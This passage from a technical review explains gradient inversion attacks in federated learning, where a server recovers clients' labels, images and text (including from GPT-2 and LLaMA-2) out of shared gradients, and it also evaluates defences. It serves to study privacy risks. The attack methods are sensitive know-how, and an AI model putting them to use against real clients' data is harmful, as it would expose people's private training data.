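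With the gradients alone, accuracy depended more on the number of classes. It stayed above 96% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but dropped to about 75% on a hair-colour task with five. This fits the formula, because an untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of around 0.01, so ignoring the offset does little harm. With five classes, the offset is around 0.2. Accuracy also dropped to between 55% and 90% when the client trained on ten batches before sending an update, as in FedAvg.

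Other methods estimate the missing probabilities. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (Geng, Mou and colleagues, 2021) substitutes mean values for the unknown quantities and solves for the count of each class. *Harmful Bias* uses bias gradients instead of weight gradients. According to its summary, the attack makes fewer assumptions than earlier ones and applies to more kinds of network.

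Ma and colleagues set up a system of linear equations in *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023). If samples of the same class get similar predictions, and $q_{kc}$ is the probability that a sample of class k typically gives to class c, then

$$B\,\bar g_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,q_{kc} - n_c .$$

To estimate $q_{kc}$, the server divides the weight gradient of class k by its bias gradient. This gives roughly the average input to the last layer for samples of that class, which the server runs through its own copy of the layer to get probabilities. The counts are then the only unknowns. Ma and colleagues report that this works even for batches of 4,096 and with activation functions that can output negative values. At that batch size, rounding alone would correct errors in $\bar p_c$ only up to about 0.0001.

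Defenses can protect the labels, but they can also make the model less accurate. Wainakh and colleagues added random noise to the gradients, and their attack still did better than guessing when the noise was so strong that the model learned nothing. Discarding the smallest 80% of the gradients worked better, pushing the attack below guessing for batches of four or more while reducing the model's accuracy only from 93.3% to 91.9%. But a result below guessing suggests that discarding gradients skewed the attack's predictions, and an attack designed for pruned gradients might do better. Encrypting only part of the gradient has a similar weakness, and *GDBR* (2024) presents a label-recovery attack against clients that do this.

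### Trained networks and soft labels

As a network learns, its predictions approach the labels and the last-layer gradients shrink. If the network in the first example now gives 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others, the gradients become −0.04 for class 3, −0.015 for classes 5 and 7, and +0.01 for the rest, a tenth of what they were. A server that still assumed uniform predictions would calculate between 0.36 and 0.56 occurrences for every class, whether or not it was in the batch. The linear equations would still give exactly two for class 3 and one each for classes 5 and 7, because they account for the network's confidence.

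Real networks are more confident about some samples than others, so a few misclassified samples can dominate the gradient while easy ones hardly affect it. When Wainakh and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in batches of eight, LLG's accuracy fell as the network improved. LLG still identified over 60% of the labels when the network reached 93% test accuracy, compared with about 32% for guessing.

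All of these methods assume that each label puts its full weight on one class. Many training programs use label smoothing instead, which takes a small fraction α of that weight and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The averaged bias gradient becomes

$$\bar g_c = \bar p_c - (1-\alpha)\frac{n_c}{B} - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

For an untrained network with uniform predictions, this multiplies every gradient by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the values in the first example become −0.36, −0.135 and +0.09, and a server that knows α can still calculate the label counts.

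Label smoothing can reverse the signs in a trained network. If the network gives 0.991 to the correct class and 0.001 to each of nine others, the target for the correct class is 0.91, so its gradient is +0.081. Each wrong class has a target of 0.01 and a gradient of −0.009. The sign rule would then reject the correct label and accept all nine wrong ones.

A server can still work out the soft label of a single sample. If the last layer has biases, the ratio of weight to bias gradients gives the layer's input, from which the server can compute the predicted probabilities. Subtracting the bias gradients from these probabilities gives the label. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Liang and He, 2024) presents a method that recovers the label and the last layer's input together. The method also handles mixup, which blends two training images and their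 labels, but it works on gradients from one input. With mixup in a batch, the class totals would no longer be whole numbers, so rounding would not help the server recover them.

Hiding the label from the sign rule doesn't necessarily protect the sample. *MineGrad* (2026) attacked language models during fine-tuning and recovered every token (a word or part of a word) from 16-token texts at all four label smoothing levels tested, from α = 0.1 to 0.4. For 32-token texts, the share of tokens recovered fell only from 78% at the lowest level to 76% at the highest. The attack uses an error signal that smoothing changes from 1 to 1 − α/K, where K is the number of classes, or 0.99 for ten classes and α = 0.1.

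### Matching labels to samples

A server that knows a batch has labels 3, 3, 5 and 7 still doesn't know which sample has which label. The exact attacks on fully connected networks get this pairing from the samples themselves. Pan and colleagues read each label from a loss vector already linked to one sample's exclusive neurons, and the subtraction cascade tests the possible labels on each sample it recovers.

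Attacks that match gradients usually recover the list of labels first. The server then assigns one label to each dummy image and adjusts the images until their gradient matches the real one. The order of the images doesn't matter, so if all the labels are different, any assignment works, and each dummy image has to turn into the sample with its label. Ma and colleagues found that supplying the recovered labels raised the PSNR of existing attacks by 6 to 7 dB on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which means the squared error was four to five times smaller.

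Geng and colleagues found that reconstruction fails if the server gets even one label in the batch wrong. The bias gradients show why. If the server assumed the labels in the example were 3, 5, 5 and 7, class 3 would make up only a quarter of the batch. Its bias gradient of −0.4 would then require a mean predicted probability of −0.15, which no images could produce.

### When samples share a label

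Repeated labels also affect how well the server can separate the samples. Geng and colleagues found that when all images in a batch have the same label, their attack returns a fusion of that class. In *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy* (2024), Eloul, Silavong and colleagues recommend that clients use this effect as a defence by filling each batch with samples from a single class. However, Pan and colleagues found that such batches are sometimes more exposed than random ones.

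Eloul and colleagues start with a network that has only one layer, so the inputs of the last layer are the samples themselves. The ratio of weight to bias gradients at each output is then a weighted sum of the samples. In the batch of four with ten classes, the ratio for class 5 is

$$1.5\,x_5 - \tfrac16\,(x_3 + x_3' + x_7),$$

where $x_3$ and $x_3'$ are the two samples of class 3. With 5,749 classes, as in a dataset of faces that the paper uses, the weight of $x_5$ would be 1.0005 and those of the others about −0.0002, so the server could simply read off the sample. For class 3 the ratio would be almost exactly the average of $x_3$ and $x_3'$. Different labels undo the averaging here, because each sample dominates its own output.

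If all the labels are the same and the network gives every sample the same probabilities, the gradient for every class is a multiple of the mean sample. The server can learn nothing about the samples beyond their mean, however many classes there are. In practice, the predictions differ slightly between samples, and these differences still contain information. The protection in a real network therefore comes mostly from numerical difficulty, and Eloul and colleagues call it "numerical resistance".

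Three gradient-matching attacks on a single-layer network with MNIST digits had much lower recovery rates when each batch held four or six digits from one class than when batches were random, and the model learned about as well. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error reduced recovery similarly, because the network's outputs can then be positive or negative and as large as the labels, so no sample dominates an output. In a small convolutional network, both measures helped less as the convolutional layers became wider, and with many more filters the attacks could recover the data from those layers.

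For fully connected ReLU networks, Pan and colleagues drew batches of eight samples from a single class and measured what share of the batches had enough exclusive neurons for their attack. On some datasets, this share was higher than for random batches. A label doesn't affect which hidden neurons a sample activates, so it can matter here only because samples of the same class tend to look alike. Similarity can increase the number of exclusive neurons by leaving some neurons inactive for nearly the whole batch.

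The two results are therefore compatible. When all the examples in a batch share a label, their error signals at the outputs are similar, which hampers attacks that rely on the last layer or on matching. ReLUs in earlier layers still produce zeros, so SPEAR, which relies on those zeros, also works on single-class batches.

Pan and colleagues counted exposed batches but didn't report reconstructions, so it's unclear how well their own attack would do on single-class batches, even given the difference in attacks and networks. Their method distinguishes samples by the ratios within each sample's loss vector, and two samples with the same label and nearly the same predictions have nearly the same ratios. A server with first-layer biases avoids this problem because it doesn't need the loss vectors.

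If all samples in a batch share a class, the averaged gradient also reveals every label. The gradient for the shared class is $\bar p_c - 1$, the only negative value, which identifies that class to the server.

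## Convolutional networks: approximate recovery by matching gradients

Networks for images usually begin with convolutional layers, where the exact attacks break down. A convolutional layer consists of filters. Each filter is a small set of weights, for example 27 weights covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. Write $x_{ip}$ for the patch of sample i at position p, $\delta_{ip}$ for the error signal there, and P for the number of positions. The averaged gradient of the filter's weights is then

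$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\delta_{ip}\,x_{ip}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so even a single image produces a mixture of 1,024 overlapping patches. The layer behaves like a fully connected layer with d = 27 and a batch of 1,024B inputs. Its gradient has a rank of at most 27, and the server can't infer the batch size or the patches from that rank. To isolate a patch, a filter would have to respond at only one position in one image of the whole batch, and the server would then have only 27 of that image's 3,072 pixel values. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2019 that leakage from fully connected layers doesn't carry over to convolutional ones, because the features far outnumber the weights.

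The gradients of the later layers still depend on the images, and they contain more values than the images do. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has about 25.6 million parameters, each with its own gradient value, while a batch of 48 ImageNet photographs has about 7.2 million pixel values. A server that can't solve for the images directly can still search for them.

### Searching for a batch with the same gradient

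Gradient matching starts from a dummy batch of random noise. The server computes the gradient that this batch would produce in its own copy of the model and measures the distance D between that gradient and G. It then works out how the distance would change if each dummy pixel changed, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. In full, it minimises

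$$D\!\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat x_i,\hat y_i;\theta),\;G\right)+\lambda R(\hat x),$$

where $\hat x_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the dummy images and labels, R penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The real batch makes D zero.

The original attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, minimized the squared distance between the gradients, with no penalty. On single small images from four datasets, Zhu and colleagues reached a mean squared error below 0.03, or a PSNR above 15 dB. For batches, they adjusted one dummy image at a time instead of all at once, which made the search converge quickly and stably. They recovered up to eight CIFAR images, with more stray pixels than in the single-image results.

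The attack required replacing the network's ReLUs with sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions, and removing its strides, which make a filter skip positions. The search needs the derivative of a gradient. Because a ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero, this derivative carries no information about whether a neuron should switch on or off. The weights were random, as at the start of training.

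Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on ordinary ReLU networks with two changes. They replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance,

$$D = 1-\frac{\langle \hat G, G\rangle}{\lVert\hat G\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert},$$

where $\hat G$ is the dummy batch's gradient. This compares only the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths. As a penalty, they used total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. These changes were enough to recover a single ImageNet photograph, but in their test with a batch of 100 images from CIFAR-100 only a few were recognisable.

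Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, reran this attack on a ResNet-18 with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The mean LPIPS score, where lower means more similar to the original, was 0.19 for single images and 0.45 for batches of both 16 and 32. The best image scored 0.18 at both batch sizes. They advise that a batch smaller than 32 is not safe, but by these figures a batch of 32 is no safer than one of 16. They estimate that the attack takes a quarter of an hour on one graphics card for a batch of 128 small images, and batch size hardly affects the time.

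### GradInversion

Until 2021, gradient matching had recovered ImageNet photographs only one at a time. Yin and colleagues extended it to batches of 8 to 48 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with GradInversion, which they tested mainly on ResNet-50. The attack first infers the labels from the last layer, then minimises

$$\sum_{l}\lVert \hat G^{(l)}-G^{(l)}\rVert_2 + R_{\text{TV}} + R_{\ell_2} + R_{\text{BN}} + R_{\text{group}},$$

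where l runs over the layers and each term has its own weight, omitted here. $R_{\text{TV}}$ is total variation, and $R_{\ell_2}$ discourages extreme pixel values.

$R_{\text{BN}}$ makes use of batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature, the output of one filter, by its mean and variance over the batch. If $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances that the server has for layer l, the term is

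$$R_{\text{BN}}=\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x)-\mu_l\rVert_2+\sum_l\lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\sigma_l^2\rVert_2 .$$

It penalises dummy batches whose features don't have the right statistics. In a trained network the features correspond to textures, shapes and parts of objects, so this is a much stricter test of realism than smoothness.

$R_{\text{group}}$ deals with the position of objects. A convolutional filter responds to an object wherever it appears, so searches that start from different noise tend to reconstruct the same object in slightly different places. GradInversion runs eight searches together. After the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, it regularly aligns their images, averages them, and pulls each search towards the average.

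The table shows Yin and colleagues' results for a batch of eight as they added the terms one by one. The mismatch is the remaining distance between the dummy gradient and the real one.

| Objective | Mismatch | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 8.6 | 10.0 | 1.35 |
| Gradient matching alone | 4.2 | 10.8 | 0.92 |
| With smoothness, pixel-size and batch-normalisation terms | 3.2 | 12.1 | 0.66 |
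| With group term, plain average | 2.9 | 12.3 | 0.58 |
| With group term, aligned average | 2.7 | 12.9 | 0.48 |

Matching gradients alone gave noisy images in which features of one photograph appeared in others. The added terms don't involve the gradient, yet each of them also reduced the gradient mismatch, so the original search had got stuck before reaching a match. If the noisy images had been a second batch with the same gradient as the real one, the mismatch would already have been near zero and could not have fallen further. The final mismatch is still well above zero, so the remaining errors don't show that averaging destroyed the missing details.

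At 12.9 dB, the typical pixel is off by more than a fifth of the brightness range. GradInversion recovers what is in a picture and roughly where, but not the pixel values. In some reconstructions, a diver or a bird was missing. Text was visible but unreadable, and faces had eyes, noses and mouths in the wrong places.

Pixel errors are a poor measure of whether a reconstruction reveals its subject, so Yin and colleagues introduced image identifiability precision. This is the share of reconstructions whose closest match in the original dataset, judged by image features, is the true original. It falls gradually as the batch grows and is still about 28% at 48 images. Guessing at random among ImageNet's 50 validation images of the correct class would succeed 2% of the time. The tests stopped at 48 images because of limited graphics card memory, not because the attack stopped working.

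Averaging protected some images much less than others. Yin and colleagues picked the image with the largest gradient from each class, and in batches of 48 such images, the identifiable share nearly doubled. Averaging weights every gradient by 1/B, so a sample with a larger gradient contributes more to the average. In a trained network, large gradients typically come from samples that the network gets wrong.

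### Batch statistics and labels

During training, batch normalisation rescales each image's features with the mean and variance of the whole batch, so changing one image alters the gradients of the others. The averaged gradient G is then no longer the mean of the gradients the images would produce alone. A server that doesn't know the batch's mean and variance can't compute the right gradient even for an image it has reconstructed correctly, unless the rest of its reconstructed batch is also correct.

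Huang and colleagues noticed that Geiping and colleagues' code gives the attacker these statistics, and that GradInversion's main results also assume them. A client doesn't need to send them. It can normalise with the batch's statistics and keep them to itself, while the server has at most the running averages for the training data as a whole. The comparison by Yin and colleagues for a batch of eight shows how much this matters:

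| Method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion: network and labels, no gradient | 10.1 | 0.73 |
| Geiping and colleagues, labels given | 11.7 | 0.75 |
| GradInversion, running averages | 11.2 | 0.63 |
| GradInversion, the batch's own statistics | 12.9 | 0.48 |

DeepInversion generates plausible pictures of given classes from the trained network, without using the client's gradient. GradInversion improves on DeepInversion's LPIPS score by 0.10 with the running averages, and by another 0.15 with the batch's own statistics. More than half of the gain over DeepInversion therefore comes from statistics that the client could withhold.

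Huang and colleagues tested the attack of Geiping and colleagues without giving it the batch statistics. Substituting the running averages gave poor reconstructions of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Recomputing the statistics from the dummy batch at each step, with the running averages only as a loose guide, worked better. For batches of 32 with known labels, the mean LPIPS then worsened only from 0.45 to 0.48, but the best image's score worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. For a single ImageNet photograph, the attack no longer returned anything recognisable. The criticism is therefore strongest for large photographs, where GradInversion had made its advance.

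Their second objection was that the methods they considered couldn't determine how many times each label appeared. Reconstructions of 16 images were worse when the attack also had to find the labels. This objection is weaker now that attackers can often recover the counts.

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, tested clients that update their running averages during training, which is the normal practice. The group includes three of the people behind GradInversion. They found that the attack of Geiping and colleagues failed on such a client even when it had only one image. Their own attack imitates the client's update, which for the mean is

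$$\bar\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\bar\mu + 0.1\,\mu .$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the old running average and $\mu$ is the batch's mean. If the client takes one step and returns its new running averages, the server can calculate the batch's own statistics. The mean, for example, is $\mu = 10\,\bar\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\bar\mu$. After several steps, the server gets only a weighted sum of several batches' means.

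They simulated nine clients training a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays. One client had a single image, and the others had between 8 and 512, in batches of four or eight. Since chest X-rays look alike, they counted a reconstruction as a leak only if it was closer to the original than the average X-ray from which the attack started. By this test, only the client with one image leaked. One of the other clients had eight images in one batch, so it took a single step per round, just like the client that leaked. Averaging over eight images was therefore enough to prevent a leak in this case.

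Late in training, the attack produced realistic X-rays from the other clients' updates, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues couldn't find any of them in the training data. The realism came from the trained network and the starting image. A realistic reconstruction is therefore evidence of a leak only if it matches an original, which the attacker can't check.

### Later matching attacks

The attack in *MAGIA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares G at each step with the gradient of the whole dummy batch and with that of a random subset of it. It uses neither batch statistics nor label inference. On batches of 40 CIFAR-100 images it averaged 19.7 dB, compared with 16.8 dB for the attack of Geiping and colleagues and 13.4 dB for GradInversion. On letters, digits and house numbers it reached 18 to 20 dB. At these levels most small images are recognisable.

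The comparison favours *MAGIA* in one respect, because it used LeNet, a small early network without batch normalisation, so GradInversion couldn't use its most useful term. The theory behind the attack is also weaker than the results. Zhou and colleagues multiply the matching terms by a factor that they say makes the objective provably tighter. For subsets of S images, the factor simplifies to 2/(BS). S is fixed in their best variant, so the factor is a constant, which can change the balance between matching and smoothness but can't add information about individual images. The real batch also wouldn't make the subset term zero, since the gradient of a few images normally differs from the average of all 40.

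*Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports reconstructing all images in a batch of 8, 15 of 16, 24 of 32 and 32 of 48. The share falls as the batch grows, but the number of reconstructed images rises. In the subtraction cascade for fully connected networks, the number also fell once batches became too large. According to *ARES* (2026), matching attacks in general still work well only with small batches and simple data.

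Other attacks add knowledge of what images look like. The server can use a generator, a network already trained to produce realistic pictures, and adjust its input rather than individual pixels until the picture's gradient matches the client's. This leaves far fewer numbers to search for. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses generators against vision transformers, another type of image network, with batches of 4 and 16. It also tests generators trained on a different dataset from the client's. *GUIDE* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove noise from reconstructions.

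A generator can also fill in details that were never in the client's data. Guo and colleagues found that attacks with a fixed generator recover only images with similar content, not the originals. Adjusting the generator's weights brought the pixels closer to the originals, but only when the attacked network used sigmoid activations. A third approach trains a network to turn gradients into images, which requires a separate dataset.

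### Recovering the features first

Many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, and the attacks on those layers still work there. They recover each sample's features, the list of numbers that the convolutional part passes on. For each sample, the server then searches for an image that produces those features in its copy of the convolutional part. The first stage has already separated the samples, so each search involves only one image and no averaging.

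The second stage gives only an approximate image, even when the features are exact. The VGG-16 network reduces the 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph to 25,088 features before its first fully connected layer. Many slightly different images have nearly the same features, so the server has to choose among them by assuming that the image is smooth or making a similar assumption.

Pan and colleagues extended their exclusive-neuron attack in this way and tested it on LeNet-5, AlexNet and VGG-13. The batch must then have enough exclusive neurons in the fully connected layers, while the convolutional layers can have any pattern of activity. On VGG-16, *SPEAR* recovered the features from the zeros in the error signals, a method that requires a ReLU after the attacked layer.

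Kariyappa and colleagues use the Cocktail Party Attack to separate the features statistically. The attack can't reward smoothness, because features are not images, so it relies on two effects of the ReLU that produced them: many features are zero and none are negative. Because none are negative, the attack can also determine the sign of each sample, which the attacker had to judge by eye for images.

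Bouros and Liavas measured how well this first stage works on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between the recovered features and the real ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Constrained matching is the hard linear version of their attack, which restricts the dummy features to combinations of the gradient's rows.

| Attack | B = 16 | B = 64 | B = 128 | B = 256 |
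|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail Party | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| Constrained matching, labels unknown | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| Constrained matching, labels known | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

The Cocktail Party Attack hardly got worse as the batch grew from 16 to 256 images, so averaging over a larger batch gave these features almost no extra protection. The attack doesn't use labels, but constrained matching at 256 images achieved near-exact recovery with known labels and failed without them. When the labels were unknown, overestimating the batch size helped with small batches. Assuming 32 images instead of the true 16 raised the similarity from 0.922 to 0.999.

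These scores are for features, and Bouros and Liavas didn't reconstruct the images from them. They rely on Kariyappa and colleagues for evidence that this second stage works. How much a feature similarity of 0.92 instead of 1 degrades a reconstructed photograph depends on which features are wrong.

### Which networks leak more

The two-stage attacks depend heavily on the layout of the last layers. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 neurons and receives features that still record where things are in the picture. ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions before its only fully connected layer, which produces the class scores. Even if an attack separated the images' features perfectly at that layer, the server would get only 2,048 numbers per image, with no direct record of position. No ReLU follows the layer, so *SPEAR* has no zeros to use.

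Guo and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack on networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, giving the attack the labels. The reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolution and deeper networks. Depth had a surprisingly strong effect, with a single image in ResNet-50 better protected than a batch of 64 in ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the attack's search getting stuck more often in complicated networks.

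Repeated labels also hampered the attack. When all the labels in a batch were different, the gradient of one image had a cosine similarity of about −0.03 with that of the batch. For an image that shared its label with one other, the similarity was 0.74, and when four images shared a label, it was 0.95. An attack that compares gradients then has little basis for distinguishing four different images from four copies of one.

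Guo and colleagues also found that trained networks leak less than untrained ones, because different images have more similar gradients in trained networks. Yin and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. For a batch of eight, GradInversion scored 12.9 dB on a ResNet-50 with especially good features, 11.8 dB on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 10.7 dB on a ResNet-18. Hatamizadeh and colleagues likewise reconstructed less recognisable X-rays from a network trained from scratch than from a pre-trained one.

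The results probably disagree because the attacks differ. The attack that Guo and colleagues used assumes only that images are smooth, so training and depth only make its search harder. GradInversion and its successor also match the statistics of the network's features, which describe real images better the more the network has learned. A client can't rely on training or depth for protection if the server has the batch statistics.

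Guo and colleagues recommend avoiding sigmoids, choosing more complicated networks and using larger batches. They say that users who do all this, and also run several local training steps and check the model they receive, needn't worry about current attacks. The advice on sigmoids is well supported, since smooth activations make every version of matching easier. But their tests of matching used ResNets and didn't include the two-stage route. VGG-16 is a complicated network, and its features remain separable in batches of 256. Clients have better grounds for choosing a small final layer after averaging over positions, and for keeping the batch-normalisation statistics private, than for choosing a more complicated network.

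## Transformers and text: batches of discrete inputs

Language models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a pixel can take any value in a range. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A server attacking a batch of text can therefore test whether each token in the vocabulary was in the batch, instead of solving for unknown numbers.

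Early attacks on text didn't use this advantage. A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of d numbers, so attackers matched gradients by adjusting dummy embeddings as they had adjusted dummy pixels. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the results depended heavily on the starting point. A later attack, LAMP, alternated this adjustment with a random search over tokens, using a separate language model to favour plausible sentences.

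Averaging seemed to protect text even better than images, but *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that recovered batches of eight sentences as well as single ones. The paper compared it with another attack, LAMP, on GPT-2, using short example sentences from a linguistics dataset called CoLA. The usual score is ROUGE-1, the percentage overlap in single words between the reconstruction and the original. LAMP scored 73 for a single sentence and 9 for a batch of eight, while DAGER scored 100 on both.

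### Testing a token against the gradient

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network built around self-attention, which updates each token's representation with information from other tokens in the same text. Each self-attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the other token's value contributes to the first token's new representation.

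DAGER needs only the gradient of the query matrix W, which has d rows and d columns. Let T be the total number of tokens in the batch, Z the T by d matrix of their embeddings, and E the matrix of derivatives of the averaged loss with respect to the T queries. The gradient is then

$$G_W = Z^\top E.$$

This product has the same form as in a fully connected layer, with tokens in place of samples, so every column of $G_W$ is a weighted sum of token embeddings. Petrov and colleagues prove that if T is smaller than d and the rows of E are linearly independent, the columns span the same space as the embeddings. Averaging changes the weights in these sums, but the columns still span that space.

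Suppose d = 3 and the batch contains only "cat", with the embedding (1, 0, 1), and "dog", with the embedding (0, 1, 1). One column of the gradient might be 0.5(1, 0, 1) − 0.25(0, 1, 1) = (0.5, −0.25, 0.25), and another might be (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). In both columns, the third number is the sum of the first two, as it is in every linear combination of these embeddings. The server can check which embeddings in the vocabulary also have this property. If the embedding of "fish" is (1, 1, 0), the third number isn't the sum of the first two, so "fish" wasn't in the batch.

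For images, knowing this space isn't enough, because infinitely many points in it could be pictures. SPEAR has to use the zeros from the ReLU to find the real ones. For text, the vocabulary has a finite number of embeddings, and a random vector has zero probability of lying in a space with fewer than d dimensions. So the server tests each embedding and accepts it if its distance from the space is below a small threshold, 0.00001 in the first layer.

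### Putting the sentences back together

The server can't learn from the token test which tokens belong to the same sentence. Trying every possible batch is impractical, because there are about 10⁹⁴ possible batches of two ten-token sentences. Petrov and colleagues instead use the gradient of the second attention layer to group the tokens into sentences.

GPT-2 is a decoder, so each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The vector entering the second attention layer at position 5 therefore depends only on the first five tokens of that sentence, whatever else the batch contains. The server can run any five-token beginning through its own copy of the first layers and test whether the result lies in the space spanned by the second layer's gradient. It starts with single tokens, extends each surviving beginning by every token that passed the first test, and keeps the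 extensions that pass the second.

If the batch contains "the patient has diabetes" and "the meeting is cancelled", then "the", "patient" and "is" all pass the token test. But "the patient is" fails the second test, because neither sentence produced its second-layer vector. This test works because the network never combines the representations of different sentences, even though averaging combines their gradients.

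For a batch of 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens, the first test narrowed GPT-2's vocabulary to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens. Adding the second test left only the 32 correct ones. Many of the false candidates were probably tokens from later in the sentences. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and a combination of several tokens' vectors can approximate the change that would move a token from one position to another.

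The attack uses no labels and no assumptions about which text is likely. It works for classification and next-token prediction. In next-token prediction, it misses only the last token of each text, because the model has to predict that token and never receives it as input. Fine-tuning the model for two epochs hardly changed the results.

### Tokens against width

The table gives Petrov and colleagues' ROUGE-1 scores for larger batches. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes are collections of sentences from film reviews. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and those of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B have 4,096.

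| Dataset | Model | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| | LLaMA-2 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The attack fails on GPT-2 when the number of tokens in the batch, T, is not smaller than the embedding dimension, d. The gradient's columns can then span the whole embedding space, so that every token in the vocabulary passes the test. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so sentences in a batch of 64 must average fewer than 12 tokens. CoLA sentences typically have 4 to 9 words, while those from Rotten Tomatoes have 10 to 27. For LLaMA-2, sentences in a batch of 128 must average fewer than 32 tokens.

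The attack can still recover some text when a batch is just beyond the limit. Petrov and colleagues discarded the weakest directions so that the space had at most d − 20 dimensions, which raised the score for 128 CoLA sentences on GPT-2 from 0 to 30. This didn't help when the batch was well beyond the limit, as with 128 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes.

A wider model gives a text batch less protection. Using a larger version of GPT-2, with 1,280 dimensions, raised the attack's reconstruction score for 64 Rotten Tomatoes sentences from 3 to 44. The attack is slow, taking more than five hours for each batch of 128 such sentences on LLaMA-2. It also perfectly recovered a single long text, 512 tokens of a European Court of Human Rights case, from GPT-2's gradients.

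### Encoders

BERT, an older language model from Google, is an encoder, in which every token takes in information from the whole text. The server therefore can't test the beginning of a sentence without knowing the end, so DAGER has to test complete sentences. Eight candidate tokens at each of ten positions make about a billion possible sentences. Petrov and colleagues test at most ten million for each length. On BERT, with batches of eight, DAGER scored 68 on CoLA and 37 on Rotten Tomatoes.

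These batches were far below BERT's limit of 768 tokens, so the gradient held enough information to reconstruct them, but the search required too much computation. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) avoids the search by adjusting all the dummy embeddings together until they lie in the spaces defined by the gradients of several layers. It also requires the dummy embeddings to span those spaces, because otherwise many copies of one sentence could satisfy the first condition. Its reported ROUGE-1 score on encoders is 60 for batches of up to 16 texts. It also works better than DAGER on noisy gradients, because noise blurs the boundary between tokens that pass DAGER's test and tokens that fail.

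### Choosing sentences that add up to the gradient

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, take a different approach to larger batches of long texts. Their attack first ranks the vocabulary with several scores computed from the gradient and keeps a pool of up to 3,200 tokens. It then builds candidate sentences from the pool, favouring those that fit the second layer's gradient and that the language model finds likely. The last stage computes the gradient $g_i$ of each candidate sentence and looks for a set S of B candidates such that

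$$G \approx \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,g_i .$$

This is a sparse recovery problem, because only a few of the many candidates should have non-zero weights $\alpha_i$. The server picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to G, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the candidate that best fits the remainder. After each choice it recalculates all the weights. The procedure resembles the subtraction cascade for fully connected networks, but any candidate may contain mistakes, so Li and Li do not guarantee recovery.

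The server doesn't know the labels, so it computes every candidate's gradient with the same arbitrary label. Li and Li found that this made little difference. Their test datasets have two classes each, so a wrong label only reverses the gradient's direction and changes its length, and $\alpha_i$ can compensate for both. With more classes, a wrong label would also change the direction in other ways and might do more harm.

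The table shows results for GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, on IMDB film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. The scores up to B = 8 are ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Li and Li label the scores for B = 16 as ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence of words. They report identical values under both labels for B = 4 and B = 8, so the B = 16 scores in the last column are probably ROUGE-2 as well.

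| Attack | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | 94.3 | 72.0 | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| SOMP | 96.5 | 93.6 | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

The reported lead over DAGER is probably overstated. Li and Li reimplemented DAGER, and their version scored only 85 on batches of 16 CoLA sentences, while Petrov and colleagues had scored 100 at that batch size, even on the much narrower GPT-2. The width limit can't explain the drop on IMDB, because the drop already appears with two reviews, or at most 1,024 tokens, in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

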